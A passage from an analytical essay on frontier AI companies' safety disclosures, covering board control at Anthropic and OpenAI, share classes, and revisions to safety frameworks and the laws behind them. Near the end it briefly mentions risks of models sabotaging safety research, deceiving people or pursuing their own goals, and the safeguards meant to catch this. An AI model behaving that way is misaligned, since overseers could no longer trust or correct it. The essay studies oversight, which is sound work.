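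A blog post usually carries less legal risk for a company than a prospectus. Shareholders who sue over a post generally have to prove that the company knew it was wrong or was reckless about it, and a reader who never bought shares may have no claim. Consumer-protection agencies can still pursue deceptive claims wherever a company makes them, and California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, set penalties for materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Even so, a sentence about the board in Anthropic's prospectus deserves more weight than the same sentence on its website. In the arithmetic above, liability reduces the number of unreliable companies willing to make the statement from 80 towards 20.

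Legal liability for false statements works best for plain facts about the past. Courts seldom punish vague optimism such as "we take safety seriously", and investors may not regard a filter that failed for three hours as important. Lawyers also respond to liability by adding caveats. If a company truthfully warns in its prospectus that it may change its safety policies at any time, a stop rule described on the next page commits it to very little.

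### Five tests for a disclosure

These arguments suggest five things to ask about any record that a company publishes about itself.

1. **Can it be checked?** Grossman contrasts a diamond's weight, which anyone with scales can verify, with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world. "We have a strong safety culture" is a claim of the doctor's sort. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) found that, apart from the commitment on public reporting, the 2023 promises gave the public no means of verifying what companies had done. OpenAI's pledge that year of 20% of its computing power to a safety project was at least a number, but outsiders couldn't check that either.
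2. **Is it costly to fake?** The cost has to fall more heavily on unreliable companies than on reliable ones. A large bill that any rich company could pay doesn't count.
3. **Is it complete?** A company can mislead people with true entries by leaving out the others. It should state its rule for what goes into the record, so that outsiders who learn of a missing case can recognise it as an omission.
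4. **Can it be compared across companies?** A safety budget of 6% means little if every company defines safety work differently. Definitions cause trouble even with promises that companies made together. Meta said that it had met the White House commitment on information sharing by publishing material about its models, but the researchers gave credit only for sharing that went beyond public disclosure.
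5. **Does anything follow from bad news?** Buyers can't easily judge how well a car is built, but they can see whether it breaks down, and Grossman showed how a warranty against breakdowns can stand in for a guarantee of quality. A safety record is more useful if a bad entry forces a delay, a payment or a board vote that outsiders can then look for.

How hard a disclosure is to fake should probably count most, because it directly determines how much the disclosure should change a reader's beliefs. A disclosure that can't be compared with others might still be strong evidence about the company that made it. Comparability and consequences matter more to people who have to act on the information, such as a customer choosing between two suppliers.

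### The penalty for candour

Companies can fairly object that the most candid of them attract the most criticism. Because Anthropic had published its stop rule, journalists could report that the company had weakened it. DeepSeek had published no risk thresholds when the transparency index assessed it, so journalists had no comparable change to report.

*The Deferral Trap*, from CPPPE, a centre at the University of Maryland, reports that in April 2026 Anthropic published a 244-page system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not intend to release to the public. Anthropic had decided that the model's hacking abilities made a broad release irresponsible, and gave access to selected technology partners instead. By July, the Washington Examiner's *Security expert* (2026) was reporting an insider's view that such warnings were hype meant to help Anthropic corner the market. Holding back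 a finished model looks like a costly signal that the warnings were sincere, but a company that expected to gain more from the publicity than it lost in sales might have done the same.

Incident logs would create a simpler kind of unfairness. Suppose one company publishes all 40 of its incidents and another publishes 5 of its 60. Anyone who just counts entries will prefer the second company, the mistake many receivers made in the laboratory game. A careful reader would want to mark the second company down, but would first have to know that 55 incidents were missing.

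The usual response is to make disclosure compulsory. If every company must report the same kinds of incident under the same definitions, none gains by staying silent, and a long incident log no longer looks like an admission of fault. Grossman distinguished laws against lying from laws that require disclosure. In his model, disclosure laws add nothing because sellers already disclose everything, but they are useful where buyers are too trusting or can't detect omissions.

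Requiring companies to report known problems removes the penalty for disclosure only among the companies covered, and only if someone checks the reports. It also gives companies a reason to look less hard for problems, so the rules would probably have to require them to run tests as well as report the results.

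## Board composition and who controls the board

Of the five records, board composition is the easiest to find, because the law already requires many companies to publish it. An American company listed on a stock exchange must tell its shareholders every year who its directors are, what jobs they have held, how many shares they own and which committees they sit on. Anthropic took on these duties when it went public in November 2026. OpenAI isn't listed, so it has more choice about what to reveal.

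A list of directors shows who sits on the board, but not who can appoint or remove them or what they can decide. Suppose a company announces that a respected safety researcher has joined its board, without saying who can remove her or who approves releases. If the chief executive holds most of the shareholder votes, he can replace her at the next annual meeting. Even if he can't, the company's rules may let him release models without the board's approval, in which case she may learn about a dangerous model only after its release.

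### Independent directors at ordinary companies

Investors usually want most directors to be independent, meaning that they neither work for the company nor do much business with it. Such directors should find it easier to stand up to the chief executive. In *The Non-Correlation Between Board Independence and Long-Term Firm Performance*, Bhagat and Black (2002) compared board independence with profits and share prices over about ten years at more than 900 large American companies. They measured independence by subtracting each board's proportion of insiders from its proportion of independent directors. Companies with more independent boards did no better than the rest. Struggling companies tended to add independent directors, but Bhagat and Black found no evidence that this helped.

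Comparisons like this can mislead because companies choose their own boards. If companies add independent directors when they are already in trouble, independence will look worse than it is. *When Are Outside Directors Effective?* (Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas, 2010) avoids this problem by studying a change in the rules. After the accounting scandals of 2001 and 2002, a new American law and new stock exchange rules required listed companies to have a majority of independent directors on the board and only independent directors on the audit committee. Many companies already complied, but the others had to bring in independent directors.

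Duchin and colleagues found that adding outside directors improved a company's performance when information about the company was easy for outsiders to get, and reduced it when that information was hard to get. They estimated this difficulty from how many stock analysts followed the company, how much the analysts' profit forecasts differed and how wrong the forecasts turned out to be.

A frontier AI company is probably hard for a board to oversee. Few people can judge whether a test for biological risk was any good, and a director who can't will depend on the staff to explain it. So a director's technical knowledge and access may matter more than her independence. Companies disclose whether a director is independent, but seldom how many days she spends on board work or which test results she can see.

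Several firms sell ratings that combine board independence with many other published governance features. *Rating the Ratings* (Daines, Gow and Larcker, 2010) tested whether four such ratings of thousands of American companies predicted later corrections to the companies' accounts, shareholder lawsuits, profits and share price performance. The ratings predicted these outcomes weakly or not at all, and ratings of the same company from different firms often disagreed.

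None of this research is about safety. In most of it, a board that gave up profits to prevent a catastrophe would count as evidence against independent directors. Still, corrected accounts and lawsuits are fairly common and easy to count. If governance ratings can't predict those, a similar rating of AI companies probably won't predict disasters, which are much rarer.

The board of Enron, an energy trader that went bankrupt in December 2001, had appeared independent and well qualified. At the start of that year, only two of its directors were executives. A former dean and accounting professor at Stanford's business school chaired the audit committee, whose other members included a former head of the federal agency that regulates futures trading and a former British energy secretary. *Chief Executive* magazine had recently named the board one of the five best in America.

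These directors had waived Enron's code of conduct to let its chief financial officer run private partnerships that traded with the company. The partnerships helped Enron hide its losses and debts. A Senate subcommittee concluded in 2002 that the directors had ignored many warning signs, and it questioned their independence because some had consulting contracts with Enron or worked for institutions that received its donations. The directors' qualifications were genuine, so checking them would not have revealed the problem. Outsiders needed to know about the waiver. Enron mentioned the partnerships in notes to its accounts, but few readers could understand those notes.

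### OpenAI's board in November 2023

Enron's directors failed to use their powers. OpenAI's directors used theirs and lost anyway.

Before November 2023, an outsider could learn a fair amount about how OpenAI worked. A nonprofit controlled the business, and OpenAI had said publicly that the nonprofit's directors owed their duty to humanity and not to investors. Microsoft had invested about $13 billion but had no seat on the board. Three directors had left earlier that year and had not been replaced, which left six directors, three of whom worked for OpenAI.

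On 17 November the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Microsoft offered to hire Altman and anyone who followed him, and more than 700 of roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. Many of them had money at stake as well as loyalty, because they expected to sell shares soon in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Altman returned four days after the dismissal, and most of the directors who had voted to remove him left (Stokel-Walker, *As Anthropic Goes Public*, 2026).

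Someone who had read the published structure beforehand would have correctly predicted that the board could dismiss Altman and that the investors couldn't veto it. The same reader would probably have expected him to stay dismissed, but he was reinstated. Predicting that would have required considering who could make the company worthless by leaving it, which a list of directors or a diagram of voting rights doesn't show.

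The episode shows that a legal right to remove the chief executive can give a board much less power than it seems to, but other cases might turn out differently. The board gave the staff very little explanation, and a board with clear evidence of misconduct might have kept more of them on its side. An independent review later found that a breakdown in trust, not a concern about AI safety, had prompted the dismissal, so nobody knows how the staff would have responded to a dispute over a dangerous model.

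### The 2025 restructuring

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. Anthropic is one too. In Delaware, where both companies are incorporated, only shareholders can sue directors for failing to strike this balance, and they must own at least 2% of the company's shares or, if it is listed, $2 million worth if that is less. A member of the public harmed by a model couldn't sue under this law. The law allows directors to put safety ahead of profit but does little to make them do so.

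A company can also give up benefit corporation status. Elon Musk's xAI began as a benefit corporation in Nevada but had dropped the status by May 2024. Few outsiders noticed until CNBC reported it in August 2025.

The more important part of OpenAI's restructuring was an agreement with California's attorney general. Under it, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, can appoint and remove every director of the business, although it owns only 26% of the shares. The Foundation's safety and security committee can also halt the release of a model, even one that meets the company's safety thresholds. Readers can learn much more from this agreement than from the 2023 structure, because it sets out these specific powers and a public official is a party to it.

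Many of the Foundation's directors also sit on the board of the business they are supposed to supervise. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit tax law, told Stokel-Walker that the agreement was stronger than earlier proposals but that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". OpenAI has partly addressed this overlap. Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning who chairs the safety committee, sits only on the Foundation's board. Paul Christiano, who joined the Foundation's board in September 2026, attends meetings of the commercial board but can't vote there.

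The agreement may not last. Jesse Fried, a law professor at Harvard, told Fortune (2026) that he wouldn't be surprised if OpenAI asked to modify it should the structure make it hard to sell shares to the public at a good price. OpenAI has already replaced the structure it described publicly in 2023, so its structure in 2026 is not a reliable guide to how it will be governed later.

### What Anthropic said about its trust in 2023

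A benefit corporation's directors still depend on shareholders for their jobs. Anthropic tried to address this in September 2023 by announcing the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of five people with no financial interest in the company. The trust owns a special class of shares, Class T, which lets it elect and remove some of Anthropic's directors. Anthropic promised that this number would grow to a majority of the board within four years.

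*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Anthropic's outside lawyers Morley, Berger and Simmerman, says the trust would at first choose one of five directors, then two and then three as time passed or the company raised more money. The trustees could ask Anthropic for any information reasonably suited to their purpose, though it could withhold some, for example to protect customers' confidential data. They would also receive advance notice of certain major actions. Anthropic's board chose the first trustees, who would then elect their successors for one-year terms after consulting the directors and the chief executive.

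In the announcement, Anthropic also said that, because the arrangement was an experiment, a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority would rise over time, but neither Anthropic nor its lawyers gave the percentages.

Stein-Perlman's main complaint in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* was that Anthropic hadn't disclosed how large a stockholder majority could overrule the trust. If two large investors could reach the threshold together, the trust would depend on their approval. If it took 90% of all stockholders, the trust would be quite secure. The announcement was consistent with either. It gave the trustees' names, their method of election and their main power, but not the threshold needed to judge how secure that power was. Stein-Perlman also noted that, according to the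 lawyers, the company and some large, long-standing stockholders could enforce the trust agreement, but he wrote that he didn't know what this meant.

Publishing the company's charter filled only part of the gap. In early October 2026, the LessWrong user loops read the latest version and found no provision that would let other shareholders override the trust (*Anthropic's corporate structure*, 2026). One clause could turn the trust's share into an ordinary one, but only with the trust's consent. The user concluded that any override must be in the trust agreement, which was not public. A separate voting agreement, which might have bound the trust to appoint particular directors, was not public either.

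Meanwhile the trust had been slow to fill its seats. The business ethics professor Ewan Kingston asked whether the trust really elected a majority and answered "Kinda." In April 2026 Anthropic announced that the appointment of Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, gave trust-appointed directors a majority. One of those directors resigned in May, leaving three directors from the trust and three others. The seat was still empty when loops wrote, and under the charter at the time the chief executive could break a tie. For several months the trust lacked the board majority it had the right to.

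### What the prospectus added

Anthropic filed its first public prospectus on 26 October 2026. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes "a novel capital and corporate governance structure" with five classes of common stock.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | One vote per share, at most 49.9% of general votes in total | Yes |
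| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| F | A company that the seven co-founders own | 50.1% of general votes, including those for the other directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | No |

The trust can appoint and remove four of the seven directors, which gives it the majority Anthropic promised in 2023. The founders' single share decides the other three seats. That share is new. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*, which revealed the plan, reported that Anthropic's leaders had never had extra voting power. A careful reader of the 2023 announcement would have expected conflicts between the trust and the investors, but under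 the new structure ordinary investors have almost no say, and the founders are the trust's main rivals.

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, calculates that each founder could give away 98% of their stock and keep their say over the controlling vote. If most of the founders can't agree on how to vote the Class F share, its votes split in the same proportions as the public's Class A votes. The share disappears once the group has had fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days.

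After that, directors would serve staggered three-year terms in three groups, which makes a board slower to replace. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, describes this as an old defence against hostile takeovers. It also reports that Anthropic has used an exemption for companies with a controlling shareholder to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee that nominates directors. She is a co-founder and the chief executive's sister. Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, are the members of the board's safety and risk committee.

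The override has also changed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the new terms as letting the founders and employees overrule the trust if they act together. The critics' main fear in 2023 was that a few big outside investors could overrule the trust. The new terms would prevent that, but they would also give the final say to the people who run Anthropic and their employees.

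Anthropic has already changed much of the trust's membership without any override. Of the five original trustees, only the chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health charity, remained in October 2026. Christiano, the safety researcher now on the OpenAI Foundation's board, had left. The newer trustees were Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. One seat was empty. Mowshowitz thinks this looks like a body for good governance in general rather than AI safety in particular. Readers can infer from the names what the trustees know about, but less about how they would act.

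### If the trust's directors wanted to delay a release

Suppose Anthropic has finished a powerful new model. The founders want to release it in March, but the four directors the trust elected want two more months of testing. Who would prevail?

The directors would first have to get the decision in front of the board. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he didn't think he had seen any explicit requirement to leave such decisions to the board. The trustees couldn't step in. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the prospectus denies them any authority over daily management or strategy. But Delaware law puts a company's business under its board's direction, so the four directors could raise the matter if they knew about the release in time.

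They would then need all four votes. If one of them sided with the founders or the trust had left a seat empty, they would lose their majority. With three votes on each side, a tie-breaking rule like the one in the earlier charter would let the chief executive release the model, unless he had a conflict of interest.

If the four voted together, the board would decide 4–3 to wait, and the founders' 50.1% wouldn't help them much. It doesn't let them remove the trust's directors, and even majority shareholders can't normally order a board to release a product. The founders could replace the other three directors, but those three presumably agree with them already. The board could dismiss the chief executive if he ignored the vote.

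The founders would have a better chance outside the boardroom. They could persuade the trustees to replace one of the four directors, which would take only the trustees' agreement. They could appeal to the employees and, if Mowshowitz is right, use the employees' support to overrule the trust. Or they could threaten to leave. At OpenAI, nearly all the staff backed the chief executive within days, though they had no formal vote. Anthropic's staff might be more sympathetic to a delay, since many joined because they were worried about AI. But they would be hearing the argument against it from the people who hired them, and most of them own shares.

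Anthropic's business partners could also press for a release without having any voting power. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic can still ask Google for another $10 billion of financing, subject to conditions, and Broadcom, which supplies computing equipment, bought about $1 billion of Anthropic's stock the day after it went public. There is no evidence that either would use its position this way. Still, a full account of who controls Anthropic should include its lenders and suppliers, much as an account of OpenAI in 2023 should have included Microsoft.

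The trust's directors could probably delay a release for a few weeks if they all agreed and heard about it early enough, and testing may need no more time than that. In a dispute lasting months, the founders would probably win.

This assumes that the trust's directors are the cautious ones, which the voting rules don't guarantee. If the founders wanted to wait and the trust's directors, worried about revenue, wanted to go ahead, the same four votes could push the company towards release. Someone who trusts Anthropic's founders more than its trustees could reasonably find the Class F share reassuring.

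### Google, Meta and SpaceX

Control of the other large American developers is simpler. Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who founded Google, hold shares with ten votes each and together have a little over half the votes at its parent company, Alphabet. Google's AI division, Google DeepMind, has no independent board that could block a release. Mark Zuckerberg has about 60% of the votes at Meta while owning a much smaller part of the company. Elon Musk holds most of the votes at SpaceX, which bought xAI in February 2026. Such arrangements are common. Lichtenberg cites figures showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in America in 2025 had more than one class of stock.

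| Company | Who elects most directors | Could they act against the chief executive? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Yes, unless the founders and employees overruled them |
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation | Yes, though many of its directors sit on both boards |
| Google | Larry Page and Sergey Brin | Yes, since neither is chief executive |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | No, since he is the chief executive |
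| SpaceX (xAI) | Elon Musk | No, since he is the chief executive |

Board disclosures are most informative when control is concentrated, which is also when they are least reassuring. Meta's annual filing shows that Zuckerberg can replace every director, so readers can predict who would win a dispute between him and the board. The filings of Google and SpaceX are nearly as clear. Outcomes are difficult to predict from the documents of Anthropic and OpenAI, the two companies that have tried hardest to limit their leaders' power. A company that divides power among several groups has to publish more before outsiders can understand how it is governed. The board committees promised in the White House accord will not do much to change who has control at Meta or SpaceX, because the committee members will still owe their seats to the chief executive.

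### Which claims board disclosure supports

Directors' names, share classes and voting rights do well on most of the five tests from the previous section. Outsiders can check them against company charters and official filings, and Anthropic is legally liable for what it tells investors in its prospectus. Outsiders can also compare companies by asking who can dismiss each one's chief executive. A listed company must report a director's departure within four business days, so some bad news becomes public quickly.

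Disclosures about a board can be incomplete or easy to fake. A charter can be accurate and still leave out an important side agreement, as Anthropic's did before the public offering. And any rich company can recruit distinguished directors, whether or not it plans to listen to them. In the previous section's calculation, a list of impressive names is closer to the easy statement, which barely changed the probability, than to the dated records of delay. A chief executive gives up much more by granting people he can't remove the power to dismiss him. One who intended to ignore safety warnings would be reluctant to do that, so disclosing such an arrangement is decent evidence of good intentions at the time, if the power is real and hard to take back.

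Board disclosure can establish that outside investors can't force a release, that the trustees have no financial stake, or that someone else can dismiss the chief executive, provided the supporting agreements are attached. Open weights and open research wouldn't reveal any of this, so governance disclosure is the only evidence available on these points rather than a substitute for openness about models.

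Disclosing who sits on a company's board and who controls it can't support a claim that a model is safe. It also does little to show that the board would stop a dangerous release, which is the claim outsiders care about most. OpenAI's board had the power to remove its chief executive but couldn't make the removal last. Anthropic's trust has never had a public dispute with the company's founders over a release, so nobody outside the company knows how one would end.

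## Published decision procedures

Directors can delay a dangerous model only if the decision reaches them in time. A decision procedure can make sure that it does, by setting out the steps a company must take before it trains or releases a model. Frontier AI companies usually publish theirs as part of a safety framework. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. By the time of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, twelve companies had one. (METR is a research group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.)

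### The parts of a procedure

A complete procedure specifies what starts it, what evidence the company must gather, who decides, who can block or reverse the decision, when the company may depart from the rule, and who can change the rule. The imaginary company in the opening section had a short procedure that barred any release without the safety lead's signature unless the board voted to override her. Readers of that rule know who decides and who can overrule her, but not what she must see before she signs or who could delete the rule.

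A company can publish its decision procedure without publishing the decisions it makes under it. Readers would then know that a release needs a signature, but not whether the safety lead hesitated or whether anyone overruled her. If the company instead announces a decision, such as a two-week delay, without the rule behind it, readers can't tell whether it would do the same next time. Outsiders need both the rule and the decision to catch a breach, because they have to compare what the company did with what it promised.

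### Three companies' rules

The table compares Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which reached version 3.4 in July, with OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026).

| Part | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A report falls due every three to six months, or a model is much more capable than earlier ones | A model reaches "High" or "Critical" ability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or self-improvement | A model reaches a level at which it could do severe harm without extra safeguards |
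| Evidence | A risk report on the company's models, safeguards and reasons for going ahead | Reports on the model's abilities and on the safeguards | A written safety case, which argues that the model is safe enough to release |
| Decision-maker | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The chief executive or a delegate, advised by an internal Safety Advisory Group | An internal review forum |
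| Veto | The board and the trust must approve if the case depends heavily on what rivals are doing | The board's safety and security committee can reverse a decision | No independent board |
| Exceptions | The promises to delay apply only if Anthropic is clearly ahead or its rivals are careful too | OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk model without similar ones | Google notes that its security measures work fully only if the whole industry adopts them |
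| Changing the rules | The board approves changes after consulting the trust | Changes follow the same route as other decisions | Google revises the framework itself and has published four versions since May 2024 |

At Anthropic, staff experts draft the risk report and ask colleagues to look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, approve the report and decide whether to go ahead. They then send their decision to the board and the trust, so the directors whom the trust elected would normally learn of it only after the chief executive had made it.

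The exception is for what Anthropic calls marginal risk analysis, the argument that a model adds little danger because rivals' models are already dangerous. If that argument plays a major role in the report, the board and the trust must both approve the report. Otherwise, it needs only the approval of the Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive. The officer also makes the judgement calls about what the policy means, which presumably includes deciding when a role is "major".

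OpenAI added its exception for rivals' releases in 2025. *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) linked the exception to pressure to release models quickly. OpenAI attached conditions, including that it would announce any such change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

Google DeepMind's procedure is the hardest to follow from outside. According to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes in companies' policies, its central rule is that a model cannot be broadly released until a designated internal body has approved the safety case. Google has named its Launch Review forum as the body that approves model releases. A newsletter review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, praised the latest revision's higher security standard but called the new governance section thin, with little accountability to anyone outside the company.

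Even detailed rules can have triggers that are hard to measure, such as Anthropic's threshold for automated research. A model crosses it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI doubles the pace of AI progress. For example, if hardware and better methods each tripled what a company can do in an ordinary year, the yearly gain would be ninefold. Doubling the pace would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Anthropic redefined this threshold in February, April and July of 2026, and wrote in July that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". Under the July wording, AI could speed up research a great deal without doubling the pace of progress if other sources of progress were slowing down.

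OpenAI's equivalent is looser. Its Critical level for self-improvement requires a superhuman research agent, or progress at five times the 2024 pace for several months. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that OpenAI never defined how much improvement counts as a generation of progress, or how many months "several" means. The essay adds that self-improvement was the only category in the GPT-5.5 system card that no outside evaluator had tested. It proposes a halt once an independent body finds that models can complete, half the time, tasks that take a person two months. Outsiders could tell when a company had broken that rule, though it might be too strict or too lax.

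### Anthropic's rewrite of February 2026

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic still called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Many readers took this as a promise to pause if the safeguards weren't ready. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed this commitment.

The new policy separates Anthropic's own plans, which don't depend on what its rivals do, from its recommendations for the whole industry. The plans include keeping its existing protections against people who want help making biological weapons. The recommendations include security strong enough to stop a hostile state's hackers from stealing a model's weights, which Anthropic had previously promised to reach on its own at a certain capability threshold. This change matters for the case for closed models because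 theft is one of the main reasons for keeping weights private, and Anthropic no longer promises to protect them against the most capable thieves unless others do the same.

Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change. Its thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high. It had supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still unclear. By the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available. Governments had also moved more slowly than Anthropic had hoped, and RAND, an American research organisation, had reported that the highest level of security was "currently not possible".

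The main argument was that if one careful company pauses and the others don't, the least careful companies set the pace of development, and the careful one loses its chance to do safety research at the frontier. The argument is serious, but any company could use it to justify almost any release, and it depends on Anthropic's own opinion that it is more careful than its rivals.

*Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund of GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, is the best outside assessment. They said that their first reaction to the change was rather negative, but that they became more positive as they studied it. They worried most about losing the pause, because a company that stopped work on a valuable model would show that it took the danger seriously, and might push governments to act. A report in which a company admits to high risk and then defends the release would get much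 less attention.

Williams and Freund also pointed out that Anthropic's old promise was weaker than it looked. The 2023 version let the company loosen its rules in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless rival was about to cause a catastrophe. The second version broadened this to any rival about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Few readers noticed the footnote containing this exception, and Anthropic did not correct the impression that the promise was firm. They understand why some people lost trust in the company as a result.

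In their view, Anthropic had three choices. It could keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and later use the escape clause, or drop it and explain why. They preferred the last, because a company that planned to use the escape clause would be tempted to understate the risk. That seems to be the best of the three, but Anthropic could also have made more promises without falling far behind. Williams and Freund suggested two such promises, one requiring the board's approval before the release of any model above a certain level of ability, and the other setting a minimum number of staff for the safety goals.

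In place of the pause, Anthropic introduced a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals that it calls ambitious but not binding. It had met two of these goals by 2 April by launching unconventional security research projects and finishing an internal report. Launching a project is much easier than making it work, and Anthropic replaced that goal with more detailed ones. Companies are likely to meet most of the goals they choose for themselves, so judging their progress requires looking at how hard the goals were.

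### Risk reports

The other replacement, the risk report, is more useful. While a system card describes one model at its release, a risk report covers all the models that Anthropic offers the public on a given date, plus any internal model that poses significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports. Anthropic must describe the threats it considered, the test results and the safeguards, and explain whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. It must also report where its safeguards differed from those it last described, which roadmap goals it missed, and how it decided to use certain models internally between reports.

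This makes the risk report, unlike the rest of the policy, partly a record of decisions. Williams and Freund wrote that no other frontier company gave such a structured explanation of its decisions to proceed. The reports also cover some models the company has not yet released, which outsiders cannot learn about from open weights.

Anthropic has promised to acknowledge when it thinks a model poses significant risk, even if rivals' models are just as risky. Such an admission would be fairly strong evidence because it would go against Anthropic's own interest. A reassuring report is weaker evidence because the people who approve it want to release the model. Anthropic also chooses what to redact, though since July it has had to disclose that each redaction exists. It has to bring in an outside reviewer only in narrow circumstances.

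### Rules that change as models approach them

Anthropic has published nine versions of its policy, five of them between February and July 2026. Frequent revision is reasonable when the technology changes this fast, but the timing of some revisions is awkward.

In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and reported a few small breaches (Anthropic 2026). In one, it had finished a round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. In another, its tests in one area weren't designed to show the safety margin that the policy required. It judged that none of the breaches had created much risk, which is plausible, and it deserves credit for reporting breaches that outsiders probably wouldn't have discovered. It also extended the testing deadline to six months and dropped the fixed safety margin.

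In May 2025 Anthropic first activated its stricter safeguards, known as ASL-3. The same month, it narrowed the standard's security requirements so that they no longer covered model theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic said the threats it had in mind didn't depend much on theft by employees.

In the third case, Anthropic said on 10 February 2026 that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, did not cross a threshold for automating the work of a junior researcher, but that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder. Crossing the threshold would have required the company to write a full argument that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced that threshold with a much higher one. Anthropic did publish a separately promised report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, so the public lost less than the rule change suggests.

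Each of these changes may have been right, but together they are also what outsiders would expect from a company that moves each limit when it gets close to reaching it. Anthropic's reasons can't settle which explanation is correct, because either kind of company would give reasons. Outsiders can compare the dates of the revisions with the dates of the models, but only because Anthropic keeps the old versions online with a log of changes.

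Other companies' revisions raise the same question, but there is less material to answer it. OpenAI used to say it would release no model with more than a "medium" risk, but it changed that rule in April 2025 (Fortune, 2025). It may now release a model with High capability if the safeguards are good enough. The change is smaller than it sounds, because OpenAI's old risk scores already took safeguards into account. OpenAI also stopped tracking, as a category of severe risk, the danger that a model could persuade people to do almost anything. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz found OpenAI's reasons for dropping persuasion unconvincing and complained that its list of changes was incomplete.

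### What the law requires

California's SB 53 made safety frameworks compulsory on 1 January 2026. It applies mainly to companies that have trained a very large model and take in more than $500 million a year. They must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks, decide on releases, protect unreleased weights and make sure staff follow the rules. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about their compliance, though the law excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Only the state's attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million per violation.

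The law lets each company decide most of what goes in its framework. It doesn't set the level of danger at which a company must stop, and a company may change its framework at any time if it publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days of a material change. A company could therefore loosen a rule, release a model under the looser version and disclose the change a few weeks later without breaking this part of the law.

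New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will also require companies to publish and follow a safety framework, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it to resemble California's law.

The European Union's AI Act is mandatory, and the easiest way for a company to show that it complies is to sign the EU's voluntary code of practice. Under the code's safety chapter, a company writes a framework and a report on each of its most powerful models and sends them to the EU's AI Office. The public may see only a summary. The legal duties behind the code have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine companies for breaking them since August 2026. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code. Meta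 refused, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. A regulator can learn more from the full European documents than the public can from a Californian one, but customers and researchers learn less under the European system.

Companies have responded by writing separate documents to comply with the law. Anthropic published its compliance framework in December 2025, and was the first large company to do so according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). OpenAI (2026) published one on 28 May. Anthropic's scaling policy leaves the legal definition of catastrophic risk to the compliance framework. Each company therefore has one set of promises that the law requires it to keep and a voluntary set that is usually more ambitious and better known. A company that broke only its voluntary promises would not necessarily break California's law, although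 a false statement about either set could still get it into legal trouble.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public test of SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that Sam Altman said was the first to reach the High level for cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, compared the release with OpenAI's published framework. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the group concluded a High rating required special safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI didn't appear to have put them in place.

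OpenAI denied any breach. It had said in the system card that the extra safeguards were necessary only if a model combined High cyber ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work on its own for long periods. It believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy. OpenAI also conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive test of such autonomy and relied on indirect ones.

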